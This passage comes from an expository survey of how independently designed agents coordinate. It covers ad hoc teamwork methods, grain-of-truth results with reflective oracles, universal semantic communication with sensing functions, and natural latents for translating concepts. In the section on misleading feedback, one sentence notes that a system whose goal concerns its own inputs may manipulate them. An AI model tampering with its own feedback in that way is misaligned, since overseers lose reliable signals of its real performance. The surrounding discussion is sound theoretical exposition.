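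If Bob never adapts and faces every code equally often, his best option is to decline, because a blind guess earns an average of 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5. But if he declined only the first time he saw each letter and remembered what it meant, he could earn about 12 of the 16 possible points against an Alice with a consistent one-to-one code. In the experiment, the agent trained against every Alice did well when the pool was small, but increasingly used a fixed compromise as the pool grew.

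### Choosing among specialists

Ni and colleagues replaced the generalist with a team of specialists and a way of choosing between them. They tested the method, TBS, in the kitchen game Overcooked, starting with ten agents trained with random private bonuses. They measured the similarity of two training pairs A and B by

s(A, B) = (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)) / (J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)),

where J is the score of the two players in brackets. If both original pairs score 200 and both mixed pairs score 100, the similarity is 0.5. A clustering program grouped the pairs by this measure, and the researchers trained one specialist for each group.

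To choose a specialist, TBS predicts what the partner intends to do next, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish. One neural network is trained to make this prediction for partners in general, and each group has its own network trained to make it for that group. At every step, TBS uses the specialist for the group whose network has agreed best with the general one so far. With no evidence at the start of a game, it picks a specialist at random.

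Ni and colleagues tested TBS with ten new partners in seven kitchens. When the agents could see the whole kitchen, TBS matched or beat the single generalist in six of the seven. When they could see only part of it, TBS matched or beat the generalist in all seven, although scores were lower overall. In the hardest kitchen, the researchers varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75 and tested with 25 new ones. Both methods improved with more training partners, but TBS improved more. Removing either the grouping or the intention-based choice lowered the average score.

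The experiment supports specialisation, but it was an easy test. The new partners had different random bonuses, but they were trained by the same method as the old ones and did not learn during the game. The networks also needed a hand-made list of 44 possible intentions. Partners from another company could have strategies that no group covers, and TBS would still choose the nearest specialist.

### Teams that change size

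A policy trained with three teammates may have no sensible way to handle a fourth. GPL, a method from Rahman and colleagues, deals with this by representing the team as a graph with one node for each agent present. It estimates the value of a combination of actions by adding up terms for single agents and for pairs of agents. GPL removes a teammate's terms when it leaves and uses the same networks to calculate the terms for a new arrival.

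Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration*, consider a robot that may join a team at any moment to help tidy a house. The robots differ in height, battery life and how much they can lift. The newcomer broadcasts its position and abilities, and its teammates reply with theirs. A language model proposes several subtasks, ranks them, and rejects those that do not fit the teammates' reports. The newcomer therefore need not infer from behaviour that a teammate cannot reach a shelf. However, the teammates must already be willing to answer and able to understand the messages, so the method requires more common ground than observation alone would.

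### Partners who are also modelling

So far, only Alice has been learning. If Bob is also an ad hoc teamwork agent, his behaviour depends on what he has concluded about her. Mirsky and colleagues noted in 2022 that almost no existing method was designed for this case.

The two robots in the corridor can fail to get past each other if each copies the side the other chose last time. If Alice starts on her left and Bob on his right, they block each other. Next time Alice keeps right and Bob keeps left, so they block each other again. This can go on for ever because each robot wrongly assumes that the other will repeat its last choice.

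A better Alice would include learning partners among her hypotheses. But Bob's policy would then depend on his hypotheses about Alice, which should include an Alice who has hypotheses about Bob. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which such players still learn to predict each other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) summarises their result for players who repeat a known game forever and always act in the way that is best given their current beliefs. If each player starts with a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability, however small, on the policy the other really uses, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

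A small initial probability is enough because evidence from correct predictions accumulates. Suppose Alice had given a probability of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that Bob alternates, starting on the left, and divided the rest equally between types A and B. The probability of that hypothesis would be about 80 per cent after ten meetings and more than 99.99 per cent after 20. In general, if the true policy starts with probability w, the probability the agent assigns to any run of events is at least w times the true one. Its total prediction loss, measured on a logarithmic scale, therefore exceeds that of the true policy by at most ln(1/w). For one in a thousand, this limit is about 6.9, however long the game lasts.

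### Why natural sets of hypotheses fail

The grain-of-truth condition is easy to meet in one special case. Leike and colleagues consider a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a set of policies, one for each round t, that cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The set also includes a policy that cooperates for as long as the other player does. Whatever an agent believes about which of these policies it faces, its best reply is also in the set, so two such agents each have a grain of truth about the other.

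This no longer holds if tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is added to the set. In Oesterheld's version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will defect for good from the next round, and a 20 per cent chance that he is playing tit-for-tat. If she cares enough about later rounds, she should defect now, while he still cooperates, and then cooperate once to see whether he cooperates in return. None of the original policies returns to cooperation after defecting, and tit-for-tat never defects first. Alice's best policy is therefore outside the set, and Bob gives it no probability if he considers only the policies in that set.

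As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, adding Alice's policy to Bob's hypotheses does not solve the problem. Once Bob considers the new policy possible, his own best reply may change to one that Alice has not considered. Adding this reply to her hypotheses may change her best policy again. The set of hypotheses therefore has to include, from the start, the best replies to beliefs about the policies in it.

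A set of every policy that a computer could carry out may still leave out the partner's actual policy. An agent that weighs all these policies against each other generally needs more computing power than any of them, so it is outside the set it is reasoning about, and so is a partner that reasons the same way. Simulating the partner also fails if the partner simulates the agent, because each simulation starts another and none of them finishes.

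### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, given some input, will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle returns "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller, and its answer may be random if the probability is exactly p. Programs that use the oracle can also query it about each other and themselves.

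The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, making the answer false. Always answering "no" would fail in the same way. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and random answers are allowed in that case. For programs that may run forever without an output, the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1.

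An agent can use the oracle to find its best reply. Suppose that it has two actions, a and b, with expected future rewards V(a) and V(b) on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than one half. It takes action a if the answer is "yes" and b if it is "no". If the actions are equally good, the oracle may choose at random, which costs the agent nothing. The agent is itself a program that uses the oracle, so it belongs to the set of policies that such programs can carry out. Leike and colleagues proved that this set contains every computable policy as well as the best replies to beliefs about the set.

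Ties in value between actions matter most in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Foster and Young argued in 2001 that rational learners cannot reach such an equilibrium if small random amounts are added to their payoffs. Exact ties then almost never occur, so no player has a reason to randomise, and a player who does not randomise is either exploitable or unpredictable to the other. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain why this argument does not apply to their solution. It does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

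Players who do not know the game can fail to reach an equilibrium even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues construct two matching-pennies players who each believe they will probably lose all future reward if they leave their routine. One always shows heads, and the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The first player wants the coins to differ and wins only a third of the time, but its belief keeps it from experimenting. Thompson sampling solves this problem by having an agent pick a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, act as if it were true for a while, and then pick again. Agents that do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium in any computable game.

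### What the theoretical solution assumes

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues showed that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer but can't determine how close each guess is. Wyeth and colleagues extended the construction to more than two actions and completed the proof for the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer had studied. Their agents are also limit-computable, but this gives no practical bound on how long a good approximation takes.

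All the players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, and they can differ in how they settle ties and complete unfinished programs. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a common one, though they suggest the assumption may be reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind. Requiring a shared oracle brings back the sort of prior agreement that ad hoc teamwork was meant to avoid. The oracle has much the same role as the random seed that Other-Play agents share to break ties.

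Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative to reflective oracles in which agents predict both their own actions and their environment. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about a similar partner's choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let q be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as Alice, whichever she makes. Cooperating is worth 3q to her, and defecting is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q, so she does better to cooperate if q is above 2/3. For an exact copy, q = 1, but it may be much lower for a partner with a different architecture and training. The proofs concern idealised agents, so they do not establish how similar two real systems would have to be to cooperate.

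Another extension covers partly predictable partners. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. The predictor's set of hypotheses may not include one that describes the whole sequence. Kusum builds a hybrid hypothesis that applies the rule where it holds and uses the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The hybrid belongs to the set, so the predictor must eventually do almost as well as the rule. If the rule takes 20 bits to describe, learning it adds no more to the predictor's total loss than 20 coin-flip guesses would, apart from a fixed constant. If the same holds for partners, Alice could learn that Bob repeats his previous choice at every second meeting, even if she could never predict the choices in between. This weakens the requirement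 that her hypotheses include the true partner, though only for an idealised predictor.

### Time, visibility and the cost of mistakes

Even with the right types on her list, Alice has to see what Bob does. In robot soccer, each player sees only its surroundings, so she may have to guess a teammate's actions from where the ball ends up. She also needs enough meetings to tell the types apart. If Bob is type A, the odds that he is type A take about nine meetings on average to reach 99 to 1. If the alternative type kept left with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, this would take about 180 meetings. A mistake would matter less in that case, because she should keep left with either type.

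The first meeting is the most dangerous. With even odds on types A and B, Bob keeps left with probability 0.55, so even Alice's best choice blocks him 45 per cent of the time. No method of learning from his behaviour can improve on this before he has acted. In Overcooked, a wrong guess may delay a bowl of soup, and the agents can recover, but two cars that guess wrongly on a narrow road may crash.

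A partner's behaviour is even weaker evidence when interests conflict. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that the vast majority of work on ad hoc teamwork gives all agents the same reward. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if Alice cooperates, a partner who plans to defect in round 100 behaves the same for the first 99 rounds as one who will cooperate for as long as she does. Even if Alice watches every move and updates her beliefs perfectly, she learns nothing from those rounds about which of the two she faces.

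## Communicating without a common language by using feedback on success

An agent can sometimes tell that a task is going badly even if it cannot predict its partner or understand its partner's messages. For example, a computer that has no information about which format a printer accepts can still check whether the right page came out. In *Universal semantic communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2008) asked whether two machines could communicate meaningfully with no common language or background. Their answer relied on such checks, and Goldreich and colleagues developed it into a general theory.

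Unlike a design rule, this approach does not require the partner's designer to agree to anything. It also avoids a weakness of guessing a partner's type. In the corridor example, Alice kept right every time because her list of types did not include an alternating Bob. If she judged her strategy by whether she got past him, she would try other strategies, and she would succeed once she tried alternating in step with him.

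### Goals, servers and sensing

Goldreich and colleagues describe three parties that exchange messages in rounds. The user is the agent with the goal, the server is the partner that may be able to help, and the world is everything else. In the printing example, the user receives a document from the world and sends the server a message, and the server prints something, which changes the world. A function called the referee determines from the history of the world whether the user has succeeded. A goal consists of a referee and a description of how the world may behave.

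The main results concern tasks that go on forever, such as printing one document after another. The user achieves such a goal if it fails only a finite number of times, so a computer that ruins 500 pages and prints every later page correctly has achieved its goal.

A server is helpful if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it from every starting state. The starting state matters because earlier attempts may have left half a document in a printer's memory. Helpfulness does not depend on intentions, and a printer that accepts only one obscure format is still helpful.

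The user normally has no access to the referee's verdict, so it needs a substitute. A sensing function takes what the user has observed so far and returns 1 for progress or 0 for trouble. It has to meet two conditions:

- Safety: if the user fails at its goal, the function reports trouble infinitely often.
- Viability: with a suitable strategy and server, the function reports trouble only finitely often.

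Either condition alone can be met by a useless function. A function that always indicates trouble is safe, and one that never does is viable.

The same paper illustrates what sensing adds with a printing example. In every round, the world gives the user a bit to print. The user has one of two printers: one prints the bits it receives, and the other prints the opposite. Without feedback, the user cannot tell which printer it has, so it would send the same bits to either one. One of the printers would then print the wrong bits, so no strategy works with both. If the world also tells the user whether the last bit was printed correctly, the user can send bits unchanged and start reversing them if the first one comes out wrong.

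### The universal user

Goldreich and colleagues proved that a user with suitable sensing can achieve its goal with every helpful server in a class, without knowing which one it has. Their universal user works through a list of strategies:

1. It starts with the first strategy on the list.
2. It ignores reports of trouble for a set number of rounds, so that the server can recover from earlier attempts.
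3. After this grace period, it keeps the strategy for as long as sensing reports progress.
4. When sensing reports trouble, it moves to the next strategy.

The list can be infinite, as long as a program can produce it one entry at a time. For every server in the class, the list must contain a strategy with which sensing stops reporting trouble by the end of the grace period.

This works because the user eventually stops switching strategies, and it can stop only on one that succeeds. If it keeps moving down the list, it reaches a strategy that suits the server. Sensing then reports no more trouble after the grace period, so the user keeps that strategy. The user may also stop earlier on another strategy, but only if reports of trouble cease after the grace period. In either case, the run has only finitely many reports of trouble, so by safety it is a success.

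The user may succeed without interpreting the server's messages as the server's designer intended. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagine that Alice's "left" means Bob's "right", and that "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise" are also swapped. Alice and Bob could still have a conversation that makes perfect sense to both. Juba and Sudan count this conversation as a success if neither Alice nor Bob can distinguish it from a successful one. Wentworth and Lorell's work on translation addresses the separate question of whether the two agents' concepts correspond.

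### Checking answers from an alien

The 2007 draft also contains the best example of a sensing method that is hard for a partner to fool. Alice is an extraterrestrial who can solve very hard computational problems. Bob has an ordinary computer and wants her answers, but he does not know her language. He tries one interpretation after another and tests the resulting answers with an interactive proof, a series of partly random questions designed so that a false claim will almost certainly lead to an inconsistency, however much computing power the party making it has.

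Juba and Sudan proved that this works for the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They also proved that for any problem outside PSPACE, whatever method Bob uses, he will fail with some Alice who could help somebody else. So even a very powerful and helpful partner is of limited use to an agent that cannot check the partner's answers.

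### The cost of a 20-bit password

Trying strategies in turn can take a long time. Suppose a server ignores every message that does not begin with a password of k random bits. On average, the user will need to try about half of the 2ᵏ possible passwords, which is about 524,000 tries for a 20-bit password.

A cleverer user could not do better, because the server responds to every wrong password with the same silence, so each failure rules out only one candidate. Each server is still helpful, since a user that starts with the right password gets as much help as it would from an unprotected server. A user that works with all helpful servers must therefore be able to find any password. It can shorten the search only by working with fewer servers or getting more information.

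Goldreich and colleagues proved a version of this for every goal a user cannot achieve alone. For any user, some k-bit password leads to at least 2^((k−3)/2) errors. This bound is lower than the simple count because it also covers goals whose referee may postpone its verdict.

### Compatible beliefs

Most servers are not designed to keep users out, but some still require an opening that works like a password. Many PostScript printers, for example, expect a file to begin with "%!PS-Adobe", which is ten characters, or 80 bits. A user that tried random 80-bit strings would need about 6 × 10²³ attempts on average, while a user that gave this opening a probability of one in a hundred would find it in about a hundred attempts.

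Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, built a theory on this difference. Let Q be a probability distribution over the user strategies that the server's designer expects, and let P be the user's guess at such a distribution. The agreement between them is

α(P, Q) = Σ min{P(u), Q(u)},

where the sum covers every user strategy u. Suppose that a printer's designer expects two formats, and the user spreads its guesses more widely:

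| Format | User's probability | Designer's probability | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostScript | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| PDF | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All others | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The agreement α is 0.2, so if the user picks formats at random from its own distribution, one attempt in five will work. In general, Juba and Sudan proved that the user's running time grows only polynomially with 1/α and with the time the server takes to serve the users it was designed for. Their theorem covers users that want answers to computational problems and can check those answers.

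The user can also hedge between two theories of what designers find natural. If it gives each theory half its probability, its agreement with the server is at least half of what it would be with the better theory alone, so it is slower by at most a constant factor.

Juba and Sudan compare this with the way a laptop recognises a USB device and chooses the right instructions for it. They describe a server that could help exponentially many users, each with its own language, because every user begins by naming that language. The user has to give the name in a fixed code that the server understands, so the users and the server still share some language.

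In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala (2011) considered classes of servers that give the user no information about which server it is dealing with until the user finds a strategy that works. They proved that a user can succeed quickly with every server in such a class only if there is a single distribution of strategies from which a random draw has a good chance of working with each server.

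### Learning from mistakes

Some feedback rules out many strategies at once. Juba and Vempala showed that certain communication problems are equivalent to online learning, in which a program makes a prediction about each case and finds out whether it was right before the next one. The incoming message is the case, the user's reply is the prediction, and sensing provides the feedback. The equivalence holds when every round is a separate task, sensing works immediately and some strategy that needs no memory would succeed. A learning program that makes at most m mistakes can then serve as a user that makes at most m + 1 errors.

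For example, suppose that a server needs the user to send 1 if a temperature is above a certain threshold and 0 otherwise, and there are 1,024 possible thresholds. The user can send whichever reply would be correct under most of the remaining thresholds. If that reply is wrong, the user can discard every threshold that predicted it, which is at least half of those remaining. The user therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, whereas trying the thresholds one by one could lead to 1,023. Juba and Vempala gave an efficient method for a larger family of strategies, in which the user multiplies several incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

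These methods are fast because the user has only two replies to choose from, so if one is wrong, the other must be right. By contrast, ruling out one 20-bit password leaves more than a million others. Even with two replies, many classes of strategies take too long to learn, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

More detailed feedback can keep errors down when there are many possible replies. In another example from the same paper, the user receives a string of bits and must send back a string of the same length. Each bit of the correct reply depends on whether a particular subset of the incoming bits contains an odd number of ones. If the strings have 20 bits and the user learns only whether its whole reply was right, it makes at least 524,288 errors in the worst case. If sensing also identifies one wrong bit in each failed reply, the user can learn the rule for each position separately,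 with at most 20² = 400 errors in total.

### A shared dictionary with different expectations

Two agents may share a language but expect different messages. Ordinary compression gives short codes to likely messages, so the sender and receiver need to use the same probabilities. Even a small difference can make the receiver decode every message incorrectly. *Compression without a Common Prior* (Juba, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) describes a scheme that works as long as the sender's and receiver's probabilities for each message differ by at most a known factor α.

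Both sides have a dictionary in which an expression can have several meanings. The receiver picks the meaning it considers most likely. The sender uses the shortest expression for which it estimates the intended meaning to be more than α² times as likely as any other. The receiver then picks the intended meaning even if its estimate is lower than the sender's by a factor of α for that meaning and higher by a factor of α for another.

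For example, suppose a travel agent program needs to book a flight to JFK. It estimates that a booking program that reads "New York" will assign a probability of 0.7 to JFK and 0.1 each to LaGuardia and Newark. If α is 2, it can write "New York", because 0.7 is more than 2² × 0.1. If α is 3, it has to be more specific, because 0.7 is less than 3² × 0.1.

Juba and colleagues proved that the average message needs at most

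H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2

bits. H(p) is the entropy of the sender's distribution, which is roughly the shortest average length possible when both sides have the same probabilities. Each doubling of α therefore adds only two bits to the bound. The scheme is cheap because the agents already share the dictionary and a limit on how much their expectations differ. If they do not know α, they can start with a small value and try a larger one whenever a checksum shows that the receiver got the wrong message. This again relies on feedback.

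Agents may also disagree slightly about the purpose of a message. *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* (Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues, 2015) models this with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has data x, Bob has data y, and Bob wants to calculate a function g(x, y), but Alice knows only a function f that usually gives the same result as g. If x and y are statistically independent, a one-way message needs to be at most a constant factor longer than if Alice knew g, provided a fixed small increase in errors is allowed.

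Alice and Bob can need much more communication if their data are related. Ghazi and colleagues constructed a case in which one bit is enough when both sides know the function, but Alice and Bob need on the order of √n bits when Alice knows it only approximately, where n is the length of x. More rounds of conversation do not remove this requirement. Agreeing on a common function first is not a general solution, because it can take far more communication than sending Bob all of x.

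### Late, noisy and misleading feedback

The universal user can cope with delayed feedback, but a longer delay can mean more errors from each wrong strategy. Juba and Vempala bound the number of errors by 3i × d², where i is the position of a suitable strategy on the list and d is the longest delay, in rounds, before sensing becomes reliable. If the hundredth strategy works, the bound is 300 errors for a delay of one round and 30,000 for a delay of ten. A user that had to guess a 20-bit password, and wait a day to learn whether each guess was right, would need more than 1,400 years on average.

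Noise is a problem if it never stops. Goldreich and colleagues allow for some false alarms by having the user return to earlier strategies, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that a good strategy wrongly abandoned gets another chance. But their theorem for this case requires a good strategy to have at least a two-thirds chance of causing no more alarms after the grace period. If sensing gives a false alarm in one per cent of rounds, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is about 0.004 per cent, so the user would keep abandoning good strategies. The user could wait for several alarms before switching, but would then be slower to drop bad strategies.

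Misleading feedback violates the safety condition. If a printer reports "printed successfully" whenever it receives a file, the user may keep sending files in a format that produces blank pages. The forum post *Locality of goals* describes a related danger, that a system whose goal concerns its own inputs may manipulate them. Assuming that the server is helpful does not rule out misleading feedback, because a helpful server may help only users that send long messages and behave in any way towards the rest, including giving them false signs of progress. Goldreich and colleagues used this observation to prove that if sensing is strongly safe with a broad enough class of helpful servers, it is safe with every server, including useless ones.

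With some goals, the user can run its own check, as Bob does with Alice's answers, but with others it can't. A patient who follows an AI system's medical advice may feel better for unrelated reasons, and an agent that asks another for a market forecast may have to wait a year to learn whether the forecast was right.

### When failed attempts are expensive

The definition of success permits any finite number of failures, however bad they are. Two cars that crash 500 times before settling on the meaning of a signal would count as successful. The requirement that a helpful server can recover from any state also excludes many real partners. A server that locks permanently after three wrong passwords is not helpful in this sense, because no strategy works once it is locked.

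Goldreich and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the damage. If the user can reset the server, a bad attempt does not affect later ones. The user can also experiment on small tasks that it does not need done, much as a person prints a test page before a long document. Whether these methods work depends on the partner and the task, and neither helps much when a car is already approaching. Goldreich and colleagues present their methods as proof of what is possible and do not recommend using them in practice.

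When two agents share part of a language, as the two Grok-3 copies in the maze did, asking a question may take less effort than making a failed attempt.

*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) claims that communication without a common language is feasible if the agents' goals are "verifiable and compatible". In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice can verify her score after every round. But if Bob always defects, she can earn at most 1 point per round however she interprets his messages, whereas each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

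## Translating between different concepts of the same world

An agent that tries strategies until one succeeds does not need to know what its partner's messages mean. This works for printing, where the agent can check each page. But trial and error is not enough if Alice asks Bob to keep a tank of gas at a steady temperature and Bob has never used the concept of temperature, because he has to work out which of his own variables she means, or whether any of them is close enough.

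Separately built agents may develop concepts that translate into each other, without any agreement between their designers, because they have reason to track the same features of the world. For example, every part of a gas at equilibrium has the same temperature, so any agent that measures one part and wants to predict another has a reason to keep track of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell give some evidence that this happens. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out most possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers find apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can merge separately trained networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

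This evidence makes translation likely but does not guarantee it. The forum post *Why Care About Natural Latents?* leaves open the possibility that a network's ontology could in principle be so different from a human's that no faithful mapping exists, though its author does not expect this. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives the conditions under which one agent can be certain that its concept translates.

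### The natural latents theorem

Alice and Bob both update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Each has a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements on two distant parts of the gas. Each also has a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions about them.

- Agreement on observables: both models assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
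- Mediation: each agent's latent variable explains everything that the two observables have in common. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so an agent that knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁.

Alice wants to be sure that her variable, Λ_A, is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could calculate the value of hers. The theorem is that she can be sure of this exactly when Λ_A also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Temperature comes close, because a thermometer in either part of the gas gives the same reading, and the parts are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

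The proof that redundancy is sufficient is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observables, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal in his model as well. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of his latent variable, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. If each were 0 or 1 with equal probability, for example, they would differ half the time. So the value of Bob's latent variable determines the value of Alice's.

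Redundancy is also necessary, because Alice has no control over which variable Bob uses. He might use X₁, which trivially satisfies mediation because an agent that already knows X₁ learns nothing from seeing it again. In that case, Alice's variable is a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob might instead use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Without redundancy, Alice's concept may still translate into a particular Bob's concepts, but she cannot count on this before she knows which variable he uses.

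The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob's variable is the complete microscopic state of the first part of the gas, it determines the temperature Alice uses as her variable, but the temperature does not determine the microscopic state. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that agents use words for natural latents when they want to communicate, though the agents still have to work out which word refers to which variable.

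### A coin seen in two batches

Real observations rarely satisfy redundancy exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. It measures failures of each condition in bits. If Bob's variable has a mediation error of ε₁ and Alice's has a redundancy error of ε₂ for each observable, then knowing Bob's variable leaves at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and she flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so if she knew that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, seeing the first batch would not help her predict the second. She can also estimate the bias closely from either batch alone. If 600 of the first 1,000 flips are heads, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 0.015, so the bias is almost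 certainly between 0.55 and 0.65. The second batch will lead to nearly the same estimate.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate with a coarser variable, the median of a batch, which is heads if more than half of the flips are heads. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Most of this comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch gives such a coin's bias to within about 0.03, so if the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53, the two medians may well differ. About 6 per cent of coins have a bias in this range, and each contributes up to one bit of uncertainty. If Alice thinks in medians and Bob thinks in biases, knowing his variable leaves at most 2 × 0.058 bits of uncertainty about hers, or about 0.12 bits.

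Now suppose Alice's variable is the complete, ordered record of the first batch. It satisfies mediation, as X₁ always does, but it fails redundancy, because the second batch does not reveal the order of flips in the first. If Bob's variable is the coin's bias, and he knows it is 0.6, he is still missing about 971 bits of her 1,000-flip record. Both agents predict the coin equally well, but Bob cannot reconstruct Alice's variable from his.

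| Alice's variable | Are the batches independent given it? | Does each batch reveal it? | Can she rely on translation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias of the coin** | Yes | Nearly | Nearly |
| **Median of the first batch** | No | Nearly | Nearly |
| **Full record of the first batch** | Yes | No | No |

The median translates well even though it fails mediation, but it is less useful than the bias because a coin that gives 510 heads and one that gives 900 usually have the same median. Mediation makes a translatable concept worth having, since a variable that never changed would translate perfectly but Bob would learn nothing from it.

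### How exactly agents can share a concept

A small amount of noise is enough to rule out an exact natural latent. In an example from *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), Alice and Bob each receive one random bit. If the bits are always equal, the bit itself is a natural latent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a fresh coin flip replaces Bob's bit, the two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but Alice and Bob can no longer each calculate an informative variable from their own bit and be certain that their results match.

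A follow-up post, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how small the errors can be. It defines an agent's redundancy error as the information that the other agent's observations would add about the shared variable. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two equal batches of coin flips, and the shared variable is the coin's bias. Bob's batch would double Alice's data and shrink her standard error by a factor of √2, so she would gain log₂ √2, or half a bit, whether the batches contain a thousand flips or a million. For two closely correlated quantities that follow a normal distribution, the agents can reduce this error by using a shared variable that leaves some of the correlation unexplained. The unexplained correlation is a second error, however, and the larger of the two never falls below about a fifth of a bit.

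Half a bit will seldom matter in practice. With a million flips in each batch, it affects the fourth decimal place of the bias. But agents with separate sensors can rely only on the approximate theorem, so how well it holds under other kinds of error matters.

### Tiny mixtures

The approximate theorem allows small failures of mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to assign identical probabilities to the observables. Even a small difference in those probabilities can destroy the guarantee. Wentworth (2024) showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that models only slightly apart by a standard measure can have completely different natural latents.

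The counterexample is a channel whose input is a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken, in which case the output is unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working. In Alice's model, the whole million-bit message is a natural latent, because it explains why the input and output match and can be read from either one. In Bob's model, the input and output are almost certainly unrelated, so an empty variable is a natural latent. Each variable satisfies both conditions to within about a billionth of a bit in its owner's model. But Alice's variable contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, so hers cannot be translated into his.

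The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one observation provides for the true model over the other. Here it is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million. But by everyday standards the two models are very different, because Alice expects the message to arrive and Bob expects noise. Wentworth acknowledges that the measure may be the problem, but would like to keep it because it fits well with methods from information theory and thermodynamics that could later extend the theory.

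Alice and Bob can also resolve their disagreement by experiment, since they make different predictions. If they send 100 random test bits and all of them arrive unchanged, Bob's odds that the channel works rise from about 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁵⁰, because a broken channel would produce that result with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. He then has the same natural latent as Alice.

This answer works well for a channel that anyone can test in a second. It works less well if the agents disagree about something they cannot test, such as how a bridge will behave in a once-a-century flood, or if they have not noticed that they disagree. The experiment also changes Bob's concepts, so a dictionary the two agents drew up beforehand would have been useless afterwards. Agents that keep learning may therefore have to keep checking their translations.

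Wentworth's partial repair is to construct the latent variable by redrawing each observable at random given the others. In the channel example, the two agents' variables still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. The general bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, and the post calls it "mediocre". Another approach is to accept only variables that remain natural as the probabilities of the competing hypotheses change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proves that such a variable is natural under each hypothesis separately. Alice's message would fail this test because the output does not reveal it when the channel is broken.

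### Learning a translation without a dictionary

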